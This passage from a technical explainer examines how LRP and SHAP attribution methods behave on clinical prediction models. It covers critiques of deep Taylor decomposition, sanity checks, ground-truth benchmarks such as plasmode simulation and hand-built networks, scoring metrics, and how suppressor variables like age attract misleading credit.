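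One advantage of LRP-0 over the smoother rules is that it gives no score to a feature the model ignores. Take a network with hidden neurons h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, and output h₁ − h₂. For positive inputs the output is always x₁, so x₂ is outside the model ground truth. For a patient with x₁ = x₂ = 1, LRP-0 gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The α = 1, β = 0 rule discards the negative path through h₂ and gives each feature ½. Sarpong and Commey list this failure as a general weakness of some LRP rules. The ½ given to x₂ does not depend on any correlation between x₁ and x₂, unlike the credit that conditional SHAP gives to unused features.

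### The deep Taylor justification

Bach and colleagues had chosen their rules largely by trial and judgement. Montavon and colleagues tried to derive rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near some point using its slopes there. They look for a root point x̃, an input close to the patient's at which the output is zero, and score each feature by its distance from that point times the slope:

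Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) × (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

A suitable root point for a whole network is hard to find, so deep Taylor decomposition treats each neuron as its own small function and finds a root point for each one, layer by layer.

Different root points yield different rules. In the example neuron, the sum is 3x₁ − x₂. Lowering only the first input, from 1 to ⅓, brings the sum to zero and gives the scores (2, 0), the same as LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0. The root point nearest to the actual input is (0.4, 1.2), which gives (1.8, 0.2). This is the w² rule, which does not use the inputs' values and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, so the second input counts slightly in favour of the outcome. The origin (0, 0) gives the LRP-0 scores of (3, −1).

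Montavon and colleagues choose between these rules based on which input values are possible. They recommend the w² rule if inputs can take any value, α = 1 and β = 0 if inputs can't be negative, as after a ReLU layer, and zᴮ if inputs have limits. For a network with one hidden layer and no positive biases, they prove that all three rules conserve relevance and never produce a negative score. They consider the absence of negative scores desirable because this amounts to assuming that the model has no contradictory evidence. That assumption may suit detecting a cat in a photograph, but patient records normally contain contradictory evidence.

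In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) dispute the derivation. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and has constant slopes within each one. The Taylor argument is valid only if the root point is in the same region as the input. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge this region. In a small untrained network, every rule they tested picked some root points outside the input's region.

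Their second objection is more serious. If the root points stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the method reduces to the gradient times the distance from the root point, so it is no more stable than the gradient it was meant to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the theory places so few limits on how they move that it could justify any explanation. The theory also lacks a uniqueness result like the one for Shapley values.

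This removes a reason for trusting LRP scores before anyone has tested them, though it doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. It also leaves users to choose the rules. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon and others, which advises users to inspect the network's layers and ask the human "what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". If a research team follows that advice and picks the rules whose maps look most sensible to clinicians, the clinicians' later approval is hardly independent evidence.

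### Do the scores depend on the later layers?

A network's last layers determine which outcome it predicts, so an explanation that doesn't depend on them can't explain the prediction. Sixt and colleagues showed that several LRP rules produce explanations that barely depend on these layers. Using α = 1 and β = 0, they made one map to explain why VGG-16, a well-known image network, might label a picture "Persian cat" and another to explain why it might label the same picture "King Charles spaniel", and the two maps were almost identical.

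The cause is repeated averaging. Under this rule every share is positive or zero. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first sends 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second, and the second sends 40% and 60%. One layer down, the first neuron holds 70% of the relevance if it all started on the first neuron and 40% if it all started on the second, a difference of 30 points. Each further layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size, so after five layers it is about a quarter of a point and the scores hardly depend on where the relevance started. Negative shares can prevent this, since a layer that passes on 150% and −50% can make differences grow.

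Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this result and measured the effect on 200 photographs, using VGG-16 and a deeper network, ResNet-50. The popular setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged, despite its negative shares. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the method behind DeepSHAP, did not converge. KernelSHAP can't have this particular problem because it uses only the model's outputs. Mixing rules, with LRP-0 in the last layers, helped only partly. In VGG-16, the last layers could then strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but not change the detail within them.

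Some of the evidence came from a model randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. Researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and check whether the explanation changes. Maps made with α = 1 and β = 0 barely changed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that such tests are a poor way to rank methods. Their first argument is that the usual similarity measure is lowest for unrelated maps, so a method that returns random numbers gets an excellent score. Noisy gradient methods benefit for the same reason.

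They also argue that a faithful explanation should stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomised. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch should score zero before and after. Strongly active neurons in the lower layers will probably still dominate the output under random weights. ResNets also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the output scores before and after were clearly correlated.

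Binder and colleagues would use randomisation only to check whether an explanation depends on the model's weights at all. As an alternative, they covered the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches and measured how far the prediction fell. Several versions of LRP did much better than gradient methods on this test.

The reply is convincing about rankings, but it does not refute the original finding. The comparison of cat and spaniel used two outputs of the same network, without randomised weights or an unrealistic model. Success on the blurring test does not rule out the problem either, because Guided Backpropagation, which is also insensitive to the last layers, did well on it too. A map can highlight the conspicuous parts of an image, which often matter to the prediction, without showing which outcome they support.

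Sixt and Landgraf later found the same thing in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Over 1,000 comparisons, maps made with α = 1 and β = 0 changed when the researchers changed the question, which enters the network early. The maps did not visibly change when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer instead of the right one. Similarly, a hospital network that predicts both death and kidney failure could list nearly the same features for both.

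Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, trace the low sensitivity to the form of the αβ rule. Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by ten leaves its shares unchanged, so the range of possible scores does not depend on the size of the weights. They regard this as a strength because it keeps the scores stable when researchers average them over many altered copies of an image.

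### Recurrent networks and transformers

Models of patient records often read sequences, such as two days of hourly measurements or years of diagnosis codes. A recurrent network processes a sequence one time step at a time and carries a memory forward. LRP treats the steps as successive layers, so 48 hourly readings make a network at least 48 layers deep. Sixt and colleagues expect rules with only positive shares to converge in recurrent networks too, but they did not measure this.

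The most common recurrent design, the LSTM, also uses gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much of it the network keeps. The four rules apply only to sums, so these products need a separate rule. Arras and colleagues, who applied LRP to LSTMs in 2017, gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. Another option is to give half to each. If a treatment code matters only because it opens the gate for a lactate value, it receives no relevance at that gate under the first rule and as much as the lactate value under the second.

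Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply computed values together throughout. Their attention mechanism replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average over other items, and calculates the weights from the items themselves. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) avoided much of the difficulty by stopping the backward pass at the attention units, before it reached the inputs. In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed a version, now called CP-LRP, that treats the attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the items being averaged. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues (2024), also sends relevance through the attention weights, splitting it equally at each product. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches and notes that AttnLRP's rule for softmax does not conserve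 relevance.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) points out that, under equal splitting, two networks can compute the same function and get different scores. Suppose the output is the product of a, b and c, and equals 8. If a network multiplies a and b first, c gets 4, and a and b get 2 each. If it multiplies b and c first, a gets 4, and b and c get 2 each. Exact SHAP scores can't differ in this way because they depend only on the outputs.

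*When LRP Diverges* also gives AttnLRP's softmax rule as one reason its scores disagree with leave-one-out scores, which measure how deleting one item changes the output. CP-LRP agrees with them more closely. Leave-one-out scores are not ground truth either, because if two codes in a record document the same infection, deleting only one of them may not change the output.

More recent methods try to cover every kind of transformer without a special rule for each. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to basic operations such as multiplication, using the record of operations that deep-learning software already keeps to calculate gradients. *HiLRP* (2026) breaks attention down into four types of operation, each with a rule that conserves relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds attribution for an item's position in the sequence, which in a patient's record could mean the order of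 events. Conserving relevance is a central aim of this work, but it doesn't guarantee that the relevance is assigned to the right feature.

### LRP and SHAP compared

| | SHAP | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs are enough for KernelSHAP; faster versions need the model's internals | Weights and neuron values in every layer |
| Other data | Background patients, in most versions | None |
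| Computation | Many runs of the model, unless a fast version exists | One forward and one backward pass |
| What the scores add up to | The prediction minus the average prediction | The raw output score, minus what biases and ε absorb |
| Choices that change the answer | Value function and background data | Rule and constants in each layer, and the scaling of inputs |

LRP needs no background data, which is convenient, but its scores therefore do not explain how a patient differs from others. Suppose the hospital's model for the 74-year-old woman is a network whose raw output is the log-odds of death. A risk of 42% corresponds to log-odds of −0.32, so her LRP scores would add up to about −0.32 if no relevance were lost. The total is negative because her risk is below 50%, even though it is three and a half times the average. Her SHAP scores on the same scale would add up to a positive number.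 It would therefore be a mistake to read the LRP scores as reasons for her raised risk.

A paper that uses LRP therefore has to report the rule and constants for every type of layer, which output it explained, how it scaled the features, and how it treated biases, gates and attention. It should also report whether it dropped negative scores or took absolute values before averaging over patients. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021), a study of brain recordings in autism, reports much of this in two sentences, naming the software and its preset, LRP-ε for the fully connected layers, and α = 2, β = 1 for the convolutional ones. From these details, a reader can see that the rules kept negative evidence and that the convolutional layers used a setting Sixt and colleagues had found only weakly sensitive to a network's later layers.

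## How can the true drivers be known in advance?

Researchers can know the true drivers in advance if they generate all of the data from equations, plant a signal in real data, keep real patient data and simulate only the outcome, or build the model by hand. Each design provides a different kind of ground truth.

| Design | Model ground truth | Associational ground truth | Causal ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
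| Data written from equations | No | Yes | Yes, if the equations state what causes what |
| Signal planted in real data | No | For the planted signal only | Only if the signal decides the label |
| Real patients, simulated outcome | No | Yes, for association given all other features | Yes, for direct effects on the simulated outcome |
| Model built by hand | Yes | Depends on the data used with it | No |

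### Data written from equations

Statisticians call the first design parametric simulation. A researcher might draw ten independent blood values, x₁ to x₁₀, for each of 10,000 imaginary patients and set the log-odds of death to −2 + x₁ + 0.5x₂. Then x₁ and x₂ are the drivers, and the other eight values are noise.

According to *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2025), this design gives full control over the data and full knowledge of every parameter, but the equations may be too simple to be realistic. The equations can also supply quantities that nobody could get from real data. For example, *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) uses known distributions to compute exactly how some features are distributed given others, which the conditional version of SHAP needs.

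With independent features, the associational and causal sets are the same. If the researcher makes x₃ correlate with x₁, x₃ becomes associated with death although the formula doesn't contain it. The associational set then has three features and the causal set has two, so the researcher has to choose which set to score against. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) uses association with the target.

### Signals planted in real data

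Researchers can also add a mark to real images, or a column to real records, and tie it to the label. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to identify the shape. All six shapes appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not indicate which shape was present, and they counted any attribution to the background as an error.

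Whether a planted signal causes the label depends on which came first. If a researcher adds a small cross to every X-ray already labelled "tumour", the cross is associated with the label but does not cause it. If the researcher instead adds crosses at random and then labels each image by whether it has one, the cross does determine the label. Models trained on the two datasets could look the same.

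### Real patients with simulated outcomes

In plasmode simulation, researchers resample whole patients from a real cohort, so that each patient's lactate, blood pressure and age stay together. They then replace the recorded outcome with one generated from their own formula. *Longitudinal plasmode algorithms to evaluate statistical methods in realistic scenarios* traces the approach to a 2009 paper by Vaughan and colleagues and presents it as a compromise between purely synthetic data, which lack realism, and real data, which offer no gold standard.

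Medical statisticians mostly use plasmode simulation to compare ways of estimating treatment effects. *Can supervised deep learning architecture outperform autoencoders in building propensity score models* started with 50 recorded characteristics of 5,735 seriously ill patients. Its main scenario resampled 3,500 patients at a time, 1,000 times, with the death rate set at 30% and the true odds ratio for a heart-catheter procedure set at 0.7. *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies* (2025) similarly used the health records of 50,337 people, with logistic regression formulas that produced the outcome in 15% or 5% of them.

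The same construction can test attributions, because the features in the formula are the true drivers. Suppose the formula contains lactate but not bicarbonate. Bicarbonate tends to fall as lactate rises, so it will still be associated with the simulated deaths. But once lactate and the other drivers are known, bicarbonate adds no information about the outcome. The formula determines which features have a direct effect on the outcome and which are associated with it given all the others. It doesn't determine how the features affect one another, because the feature values are real, not simulated.

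Schreck, Saadati and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Plasmode Simulations*, dispute the common claim that plasmode data come as close as possible to reality. The features are real, but an invented formula generates the outcome, and this can erase real relationships between the two. The formula also gives an advantage to models that resemble it. A logistic formula helps logistic regression, and a formula with few drivers helps models that select few features.

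Their own example used gene activity in 1,098 women with breast cancer. They fitted a lasso to predict age at diagnosis from 5,000 genes, then treated its 232 non-zero coefficients as the truth and simulated new ages from them. The simulated ages had a similar average to the real ones but a narrower range.

*When bad adjustment looks good* (2026) describes a subtler failure in studies of treatment effects, where a badly specified method appears to work because the simulated treatment has little to do with the patients' characteristics. Even a crude estimate is then close to the truth. An attribution test has the same weakness if its drivers don't correlate with anything else in the record, because almost any method would find them.

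### When the model ignores the signal

In all three designs, researchers control the data but not how the trained model uses it to predict the outcome. A mismatch between the attribution scores and the planted drivers may therefore come from the model rather than the attribution method.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The trained network classified every training image correctly but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution that gave the central objects zero would have been faithful to this network but counted as wrong if compared with the design. A network's accuracy also doesn't show whether it recognises a square by its whole area, its sides or its corners.

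In the bicarbonate example, a model might rely on bicarbonate as a stand-in for lactate. A high score for bicarbonate would then accurately reflect the model but misidentify the driver. An error in either the model or the attribution method would mislead a doctor looking for the driver, so the test is still a valid check of the whole chain from data to score. However, it can't show which of the two is at fault.

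The usual safeguard is to require high accuracy. The models of Domeniconi and colleagues classified about 99% of the test shapes correctly, and since the backgrounds carried no information about the class, the models must have used the shapes, though perhaps only parts of them. Missing attribution inside a shape may therefore reflect a part the model ignored. Attribution outside the shape is harder to explain by the model's behavior, although a model can use a background feature as a suppressor.

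Even a perfect model makes mistakes on simulated deaths, because the formula gives each patient only a probability of dying and the simulation then draws the outcome at random. An accuracy threshold should therefore be set relative to the accuracy of predictions made with the formula itself.

A more direct check is to remove the planted signal and measure the effect on the predictions. If erasing the cross from the X-rays leaves them unchanged, the model wasn't using it. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was using at least part of the cross, though perhaps along with other features. To test for those, the researcher keeps the planted signal and shuffles everything else between patients. If the predictions change, the model also depends on features the researcher didn't plant, and attributions to them are correct. Both checks give the model unfamiliar inputs, so a small change in its output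 is weak evidence.

Zhou and colleagues (2022) reassign labels at random before planting the signal, which weakens or destroys the link between the original content and the label. They then alter each input to match its new label. If a coin toss decides whether an X-ray counts as "tumour", nothing in the original image can predict the label, so a model that scores above 50% on new images must be using the planted signal, such as a cross.

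Partial relabelling also works. If the researcher relabels 40% of the images by coin toss and keeps the other labels, a model that ignores the cross can be right about at most 80% of all the images (the untouched 60% plus half of the rest). A model that scores 95% must be using the cross, though it may be using the tumours too. Zhou and colleagues used this procedure to test heat maps for images, rationales (passages that a text model selects as the basis for its answer) and attention weights. They found several deficiencies and recommended testing any new attribution method against ground truth before deployment. Relabelling guarantees that the model uses the signal, but the researcher still can't tell which part of it the model uses.

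### Models built by hand

Zhang and colleagues remove the remaining doubt by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. To detect a green value of exactly 127, it uses one unit that responds to values above 126 and another that responds to values above 127. It subtracts the second unit's output from the first's, which gives 1 at 127 and 0 at every other whole number. Three such detectors, one each for red, green and blue, feed a neuron that is active only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. With 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, the network is comparable in size to a small ordinary image network.

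Every pixel in a coloured patch affects this network's output, and all pixels of the same colour affect it equally. The sign of each effect is also known, because pixels of a rival colour lower the probability of the winning one. DeepSHAP found the right pixels when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs. It failed their test when they scored the positive or the negative pixels alone, and it often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In a clinical model, this kind of error would present a protective factor as a danger.

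They also tested integrated gradients, a relative of Gradient SHAP that uses a single reference image. It passed when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey. It failed when the reference was black, which looks nearly the same to a person and is the default in many applications.

*BEAM* (Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues, 2027), presented in August 2026 by researchers in Groningen, Twente and Delft, extends the idea to hand-built transformers as well as convolutional networks. It criticises many earlier tests for using "guessed" ground truth. The attribution methods in its benchmark explained positive and negative pixels with unequal fidelity, misrepresented non-linear relationships, and highlighted every instance of a concept even when only some affected the output.

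The methods also failed to show that an image belonged to a class because something was absent. Guessed ground truth can leave out absent features too. In *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Tjoa and Guan drew artificial cells, some with a bar across the middle and some without. Their ground truth for a cell without a bar marks its border and body, although a network might recognise it by the missing bar. Absence also matters in medicine. A low predicted risk may depend on the patient not needing norepinephrine, but LRP can't assign relevance to that fact if the record codes it as zero.

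Hand-built models can also expose faulty software. *XAI-Units* (2025) runs attribution methods through small tests of specific model behaviours, much as programmers test individual functions, and found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library.

A method that fails on a hand-built model can't be trusted on every model of that type, but a pass proves much less, because a method that works on a colour counter may still fail on a trained hospital network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one and that they tested only image tasks. A hand-built model also contains no information about what is true of patients.

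### Scoring an attribution

Suppose a simulated outcome depends on two of ten features, lactate and creatinine, and two attribution methods produce these scores. The scores are absolute values, and each column adds up to 100.

| Feature | True driver? | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Yes | 30 | 14 |
| Creatinine | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Blood pressure | No | 20 | 9 |
| Age | No | 10 | 9 |
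| Heart rate | No | 8 | 9 |
| Sodium | No | 6 | 9 |
| Bicarbonate | No | 5 | 9 |
| Temperature | No | 3 | 9 |
| Glucose | No | 2 | 9 |
| White-cell count | No | 1 | 9 |

Precision among the top k features is the number of true drivers in the top k, divided by k. With k = 2, method A scores ½ because only one of its top two features, lactate and blood pressure, is a true driver. Method B scores 1 because both of its top two are true drivers. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that goes to true drivers. It is (30 + 15)/100 = 0.45 for method A and (14 + 14)/100 = 0.28 for method B, so method B is better by precision and method A is better by mass accuracy. Precision is more useful to someone reading a top-ten list, while mass accuracy shows how much of the score goes to features that aren't true drivers.

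Attribution scores depend on how much of the input the researcher counts as ground truth. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* tests networks on questions about pictures of simple objects. On a set of colour questions, LRP's mean mass accuracy was 0.87 when only the object the question was about counted as correct, and 0.96 when every object in the picture did.

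Earth mover's distance treats the scores and the ground truth as two piles of earth of equal weight and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the weight moved times how far it moves. If all the credit falls one pixel away from the only correct pixel, the earth mover's distance is 1, and if it falls 40 pixels away, the distance is 40. Mass accuracy is 0 in both cases. The features in a patient table have no natural distances between them. If every feature is treated as one step from every other and each driver should get half of the credit, the earth mover's distance is 0.55 for method A and 0.72 for method B, which is just 1 minus each method's mass accuracy.

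Rank correlation compares two orderings. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. If the true order is lactate, creatinine, age and a method swaps the last two, then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.5. The measure suits a formula that gives every feature a different effect. It is awkward with two drivers and eight irrelevant features, because the irrelevant ones have no true order. Some benchmarks compare scores with the exact Shapley values of a known function instead. That measures how well the software estimates Shapley values, and takes for granted that Shapley values are the right answer.

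The loosest measure is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the target. Method A would pass even though it assigns more than half of its attribution to irrelevant features.

### Why a baseline must ignore the model

Whether a precision of ½ is good depends on the precision achievable without using the model. Random scores would average 0.2 in the ten-feature example and 0.05 if there were two drivers among 40 features. For images, a stronger baseline is an edge filter, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Planted shapes have sharp outlines, so the filter may find them without using the network.

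For patient records, the natural baseline is each feature's correlation with the outcome. If two strong drivers also have the highest correlations, this baseline gets perfect precision. Perfect precision from SHAP would then not be evidence that its scores reflect the model, or that it adds anything to a table of correlations. The test becomes informative when the baseline does badly, for instance because blood pressure, which correlates with death only through lactate, outranks the true driver creatinine.

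### Tests that use no ground truth

Most evaluations of attribution methods use trained models and real data, for which the true drivers are unknown. Deletion tests, such as the blurring of photographs by Binder and colleagues, remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far the prediction falls. Insertion tests add these features back to an empty input. Both tests can create inputs as unlike the training data as the impossible patients of marginal SHAP, so the model's output may change for that reason alone.

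Zhang and colleagues gave their colour counter extra channels that react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, to measure how much such reactions weaken the deletion and insertion tests. They ranked the attribution methods by their agreement with ground truth and again by each test, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. For deletion, the correlation was 0.61 without the extra channels and 0.47 with them. For insertion, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02, which means the test's ranking was essentially unrelated to the true one.

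Explanations that contain no information can score well on some of these tests. Average Drop multiplies an image by its attribution map and measures how much confidence the model loses, so a map that marks every pixel as fully important gets the best possible score. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. On 1,000 photographs, it did about as well on Average Drop as real attribution methods. It correctly scored low on ROAD, a test that compares removing the top-ranked pixels first with removing the bottom-ranked ones first.

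Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found similar failures on tabular data. They damaged explanations, including SHAP's, by known amounts and checked which quality measures detected the damage. Infidelity, which compares the scores with the model's response to altered inputs, failed to detect that they had shuffled an explanation. Two measures that reward short, concentrated explanations rated damaged versions better than intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer propose rebuilding the model's predictions from the explanation alone. This is a sensible test of how much information an explanation carries, but if lactate and bicarbonate are correlated, an explanation that credits the wrong one could still predict the model's output well.

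Combining many tests doesn't solve the problem if they disagree. Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 attribution methods using 20 measures in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. On images, the faithfulness measures agreed on KernelSHAP's rank significantly better than chance in 78% of the combinations of dataset and network, but on LRP's rank in only 22%. LRP could therefore look good or bad depending on which measure a researcher chose.

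Retraining avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers delete the top-ranked features from every case, train a new model on the remaining features, and measure how much accuracy drops. But the new model may use different features from the original. Suppose the original model used the cuff blood pressure and not the duplicate reading from the arterial line, so a correct attribution ranks the cuff first. After the cuff reading is deleted, the new model uses the arterial-line reading and is just as accurate, so the test counts a correct attribution as a failure.

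Stability tests check whether nearly identical patients get nearly identical scores. A method can pass perfectly by giving every patient the same scores, and a faithful method can fail if the model's output changes abruptly, say at a lactate of 4. All of these tests can reveal suspicious behaviour, but none can show that lactate drove a prediction, because none compares the scores with known drivers.

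### A plasmode test on a hospital's own cohort

A clinical team could test its procedure on its own patients' data before publishing a SHAP or LRP ranking. The outline below follows the steps that Schreck and colleagues recommend, adapted for feature attribution.

1. Set aside the recorded deaths and divide the patients into a training group and a test group. This has to happen before any resampling, or copies of the same patient may end up in both groups.
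2. Choose a few drivers, including some that correlate strongly with features left out of the formula. Include one that clinicians would not expect and leave out one that they would, so that a plausible ranking and a correct one can differ.
3. Write the formula. With standardised features it might be: log-odds of death = b + 0.9 × lactate + 0.6 × creatinine − 0.6 × sodium. Age has no effect. Choose b so that the death rate matches the real one, and plan a second version with a threshold or an interaction, since a purely additive formula favours simple models.
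4. Resample patients within each group, keeping each patient's record whole and repeated admissions together. Schreck and colleagues suggest drawing fewer patients than the cohort contains, with replacement, and checking that the correlations between features survive. Then draw each patient's simulated outcome from the formula.
5. Train the same type of model as in the planned paper, with the same tuning. Compare its accuracy on the test group with that of the formula itself, which is the best any model could do.
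6. Shuffle each driver among the test patients and see how much accuracy the model loses. Then shuffle the other features to find out whether the model relies on any of them.
7. Calculate the attributions with the settings planned for the paper, including the background data for SHAP or the layer rules for LRP. Score them for precision and mass accuracy, next to random scores and plain correlations.
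8. Repeat with new samples until the average scores settle, and with different sets of drivers. In the breast-cancer example, the results settled after about 300 simulated datasets.

The team can also vary the size of the cohort, since a ranking that recovers the drivers with 800 patients may not do so with 100. *Exploring the effects of mechanical ventilator settings with modified vector-valued treatment policies* (2025) varied cohort size in a plasmode study of treatment effects, using between 100 and 800 patients from a public intensive-care database and between 10 and 80 characteristics per patient.

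If age keeps ranking near the top even though the formula gives it no effect, step 6 helps locate the error. Either the model learned to use age as a substitute for something else, or the attribution method credited a feature the model ignores. The team's ranking for real deaths could contain the same error.

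## Why do SHAP and LRP credit variables unrelated to the outcome?

A feature unrelated to the outcome can get a high score even if the model is as accurate as possible and the attribution method describes the model correctly. This happens with suppressor variables, such as age in the case of the 74-year-old patient. If the score is meant to identify a driver of the outcome, it is a false-positive attribution, meaning a substantial score for a feature outside the ground truth. More data and better training don't remove the false positive, because the model can't reach its best accuracy without the suppressor.

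### Age, blood pressure and a disease

Suppose a healthy person's average systolic blood pressure is 100 mmHg plus half their age, so 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70. A disease that is equally common at every age raises it by 15 mmHg. A reading of 135 is normal for a 70-year-old but 20 mmHg too high for a 30-year-old, so a model that uses only blood pressure can't reliably distinguish healthy old people from sick young ones. A better model subtracts half the patient's age from the reading.

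Age therefore has a negative weight in the better model. If the average patient is 50, marginal SHAP gives age a score of −10 for a 70-year-old and +10 for a 30-year-old. A clinician could easily conclude that the disease mainly affects young people, although it affects every age group equally.

Age alone does not help predict the disease, but it does once blood pressure is known. Among people with a reading of 135, the younger ones are more likely to be ill. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes suppressors like age as independent of the outcome but dependent on it given other features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with confounders, which influence both the outcome and another feature. Both can improve predictions, and attribution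 scores do not show whether a feature is a suppressor or a confounder.

### The best model for two features

Wilming and colleagues reduce the problem to two features:

x = az + η, with a = (1, 0) and y = z

The outcome y is +1 for people with the disease and −1 for people without it, and the two groups are equally large. The feature x₁ stands for blood pressure and x₂ for age, each measured as a difference from its average. Because a is (1, 0), the signal z enters only the first feature, so x₁ = z + η₁ and x₂ = η₂. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c.

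Since x₂ is pure noise, it can't predict the outcome alone. But it reveals part of the noise in x₁. For a given x₂, the best guess of η₁ is (c s₁/s₂)x₂, and the best linear model subtracts this guess from x₁:

f(x) ∝ x₁ − (c s₁/s₂)x₂, so w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂

The general formula for the optimal classifier in this setting gives the same ratio. It is w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature values of the two groups.

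With c = 0.8 and s₁ = s₂ = 1, the weights are about 0.78 and −0.62 when scaled so that their squares sum to 1. Subtracting the guess reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6. The share of people classified correctly rises from 84% with x₁ alone to 95% with both features, although x₂ alone does no better than chance.

For a linear model whose features average zero, each feature's marginal SHAP score is its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ. The typical size of this score (its root mean square over all patients) is 1.10 for x₁ and 0.62 for x₂. The uninformative feature, x₂, therefore gets about 57% as much credit as the informative one, x₁, and has the larger score for roughly a quarter of patients.

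In general, this ratio is |c|s₁/√(1 + s₁²). It depends on how noisy the informative feature is and how much of that noise the suppressor shares. It is always below 1, so a global SHAP ranking for this two-feature model would still put blood pressure first. But clinical models have dozens of features, and a suppressor could easily outrank a genuine but weak predictor.

Haufe and colleagues also give a simpler example, in which X₁ = Y − X₂ and X₂ is independent of the outcome Y. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. A person with Y = 1 and X₂ = 3 has X₁ = −2. If both features average zero, the scores are −2 for X₁ and +3 for X₂. Yet the model's output equals Y, so it is independent of X₂. If X₂ rises by one unit in the real world, X₁ falls by one unit and the prediction stays the same. The prediction changes only if someone overwrites X₂ in the model's input and leaves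 X₁ alone. Whether the model "uses" X₂ depends on which of these changes is meant.

### How LRP inherits the weights

A linear model is a neural network with a single neuron, and LRP-0 gives each input a score of wᵢxᵢ. In the two-feature model above, these scores are the same as the marginal SHAP scores, so switching from SHAP to LRP would not help.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, explain why the backward pass can't repair this. They split the input into a signal s, which carries information about the outcome, and a distractor d, which does not. The distractor's contributions cancel when the model adds up its weighted inputs, but LRP-0 reports the products before they cancel:

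w ⊙ x = w ⊙ s + w ⊙ d

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. The second term sums to zero over all the features, but it isn't zero for every feature. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a correct attribution would contain only the first term.

In their example, x₁ is the outcome plus a distractor, x₂ is the distractor alone, and the model subtracts x₂ from x₁. For a person with an outcome of 1 and a distractor of −2, the features are −1 and −2, and the output is 1. The LRP rules divide it as follows:

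| Rule | Informative feature x₁ | Suppressor x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only, the answer Kindermans and colleagues want | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w² rule | ½ | ½ |

With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP gives all the credit to a feature that carries no information about the outcome. If the distractor were +2, x₁ would get all the credit instead, because it would make the only positive contribution.

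The weights are a poor guide to where the signal is. Kindermans and colleagues show that if the proportions in which the distractor affects the features change, the optimal weights must also change to keep cancelling it, even though the signal stays in the same place. If age and blood pressure were related differently in another hospital's patients, the weight for age and the scores would therefore differ, even if the disease had the same effect there.

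### Why conditional SHAP does not solve the problem

Conditional SHAP only partly recognises a suppressor, even though it takes correlations between features into account. For example, a person might have x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −1 in the model with weights 0.78 and −0.62. Here x₁ is nearly neutral, but the low x₂ suggests that noise has pulled x₁ down, so the model's output shifts towards disease.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
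|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| x₂ only | 0.62 | 0 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.78 |

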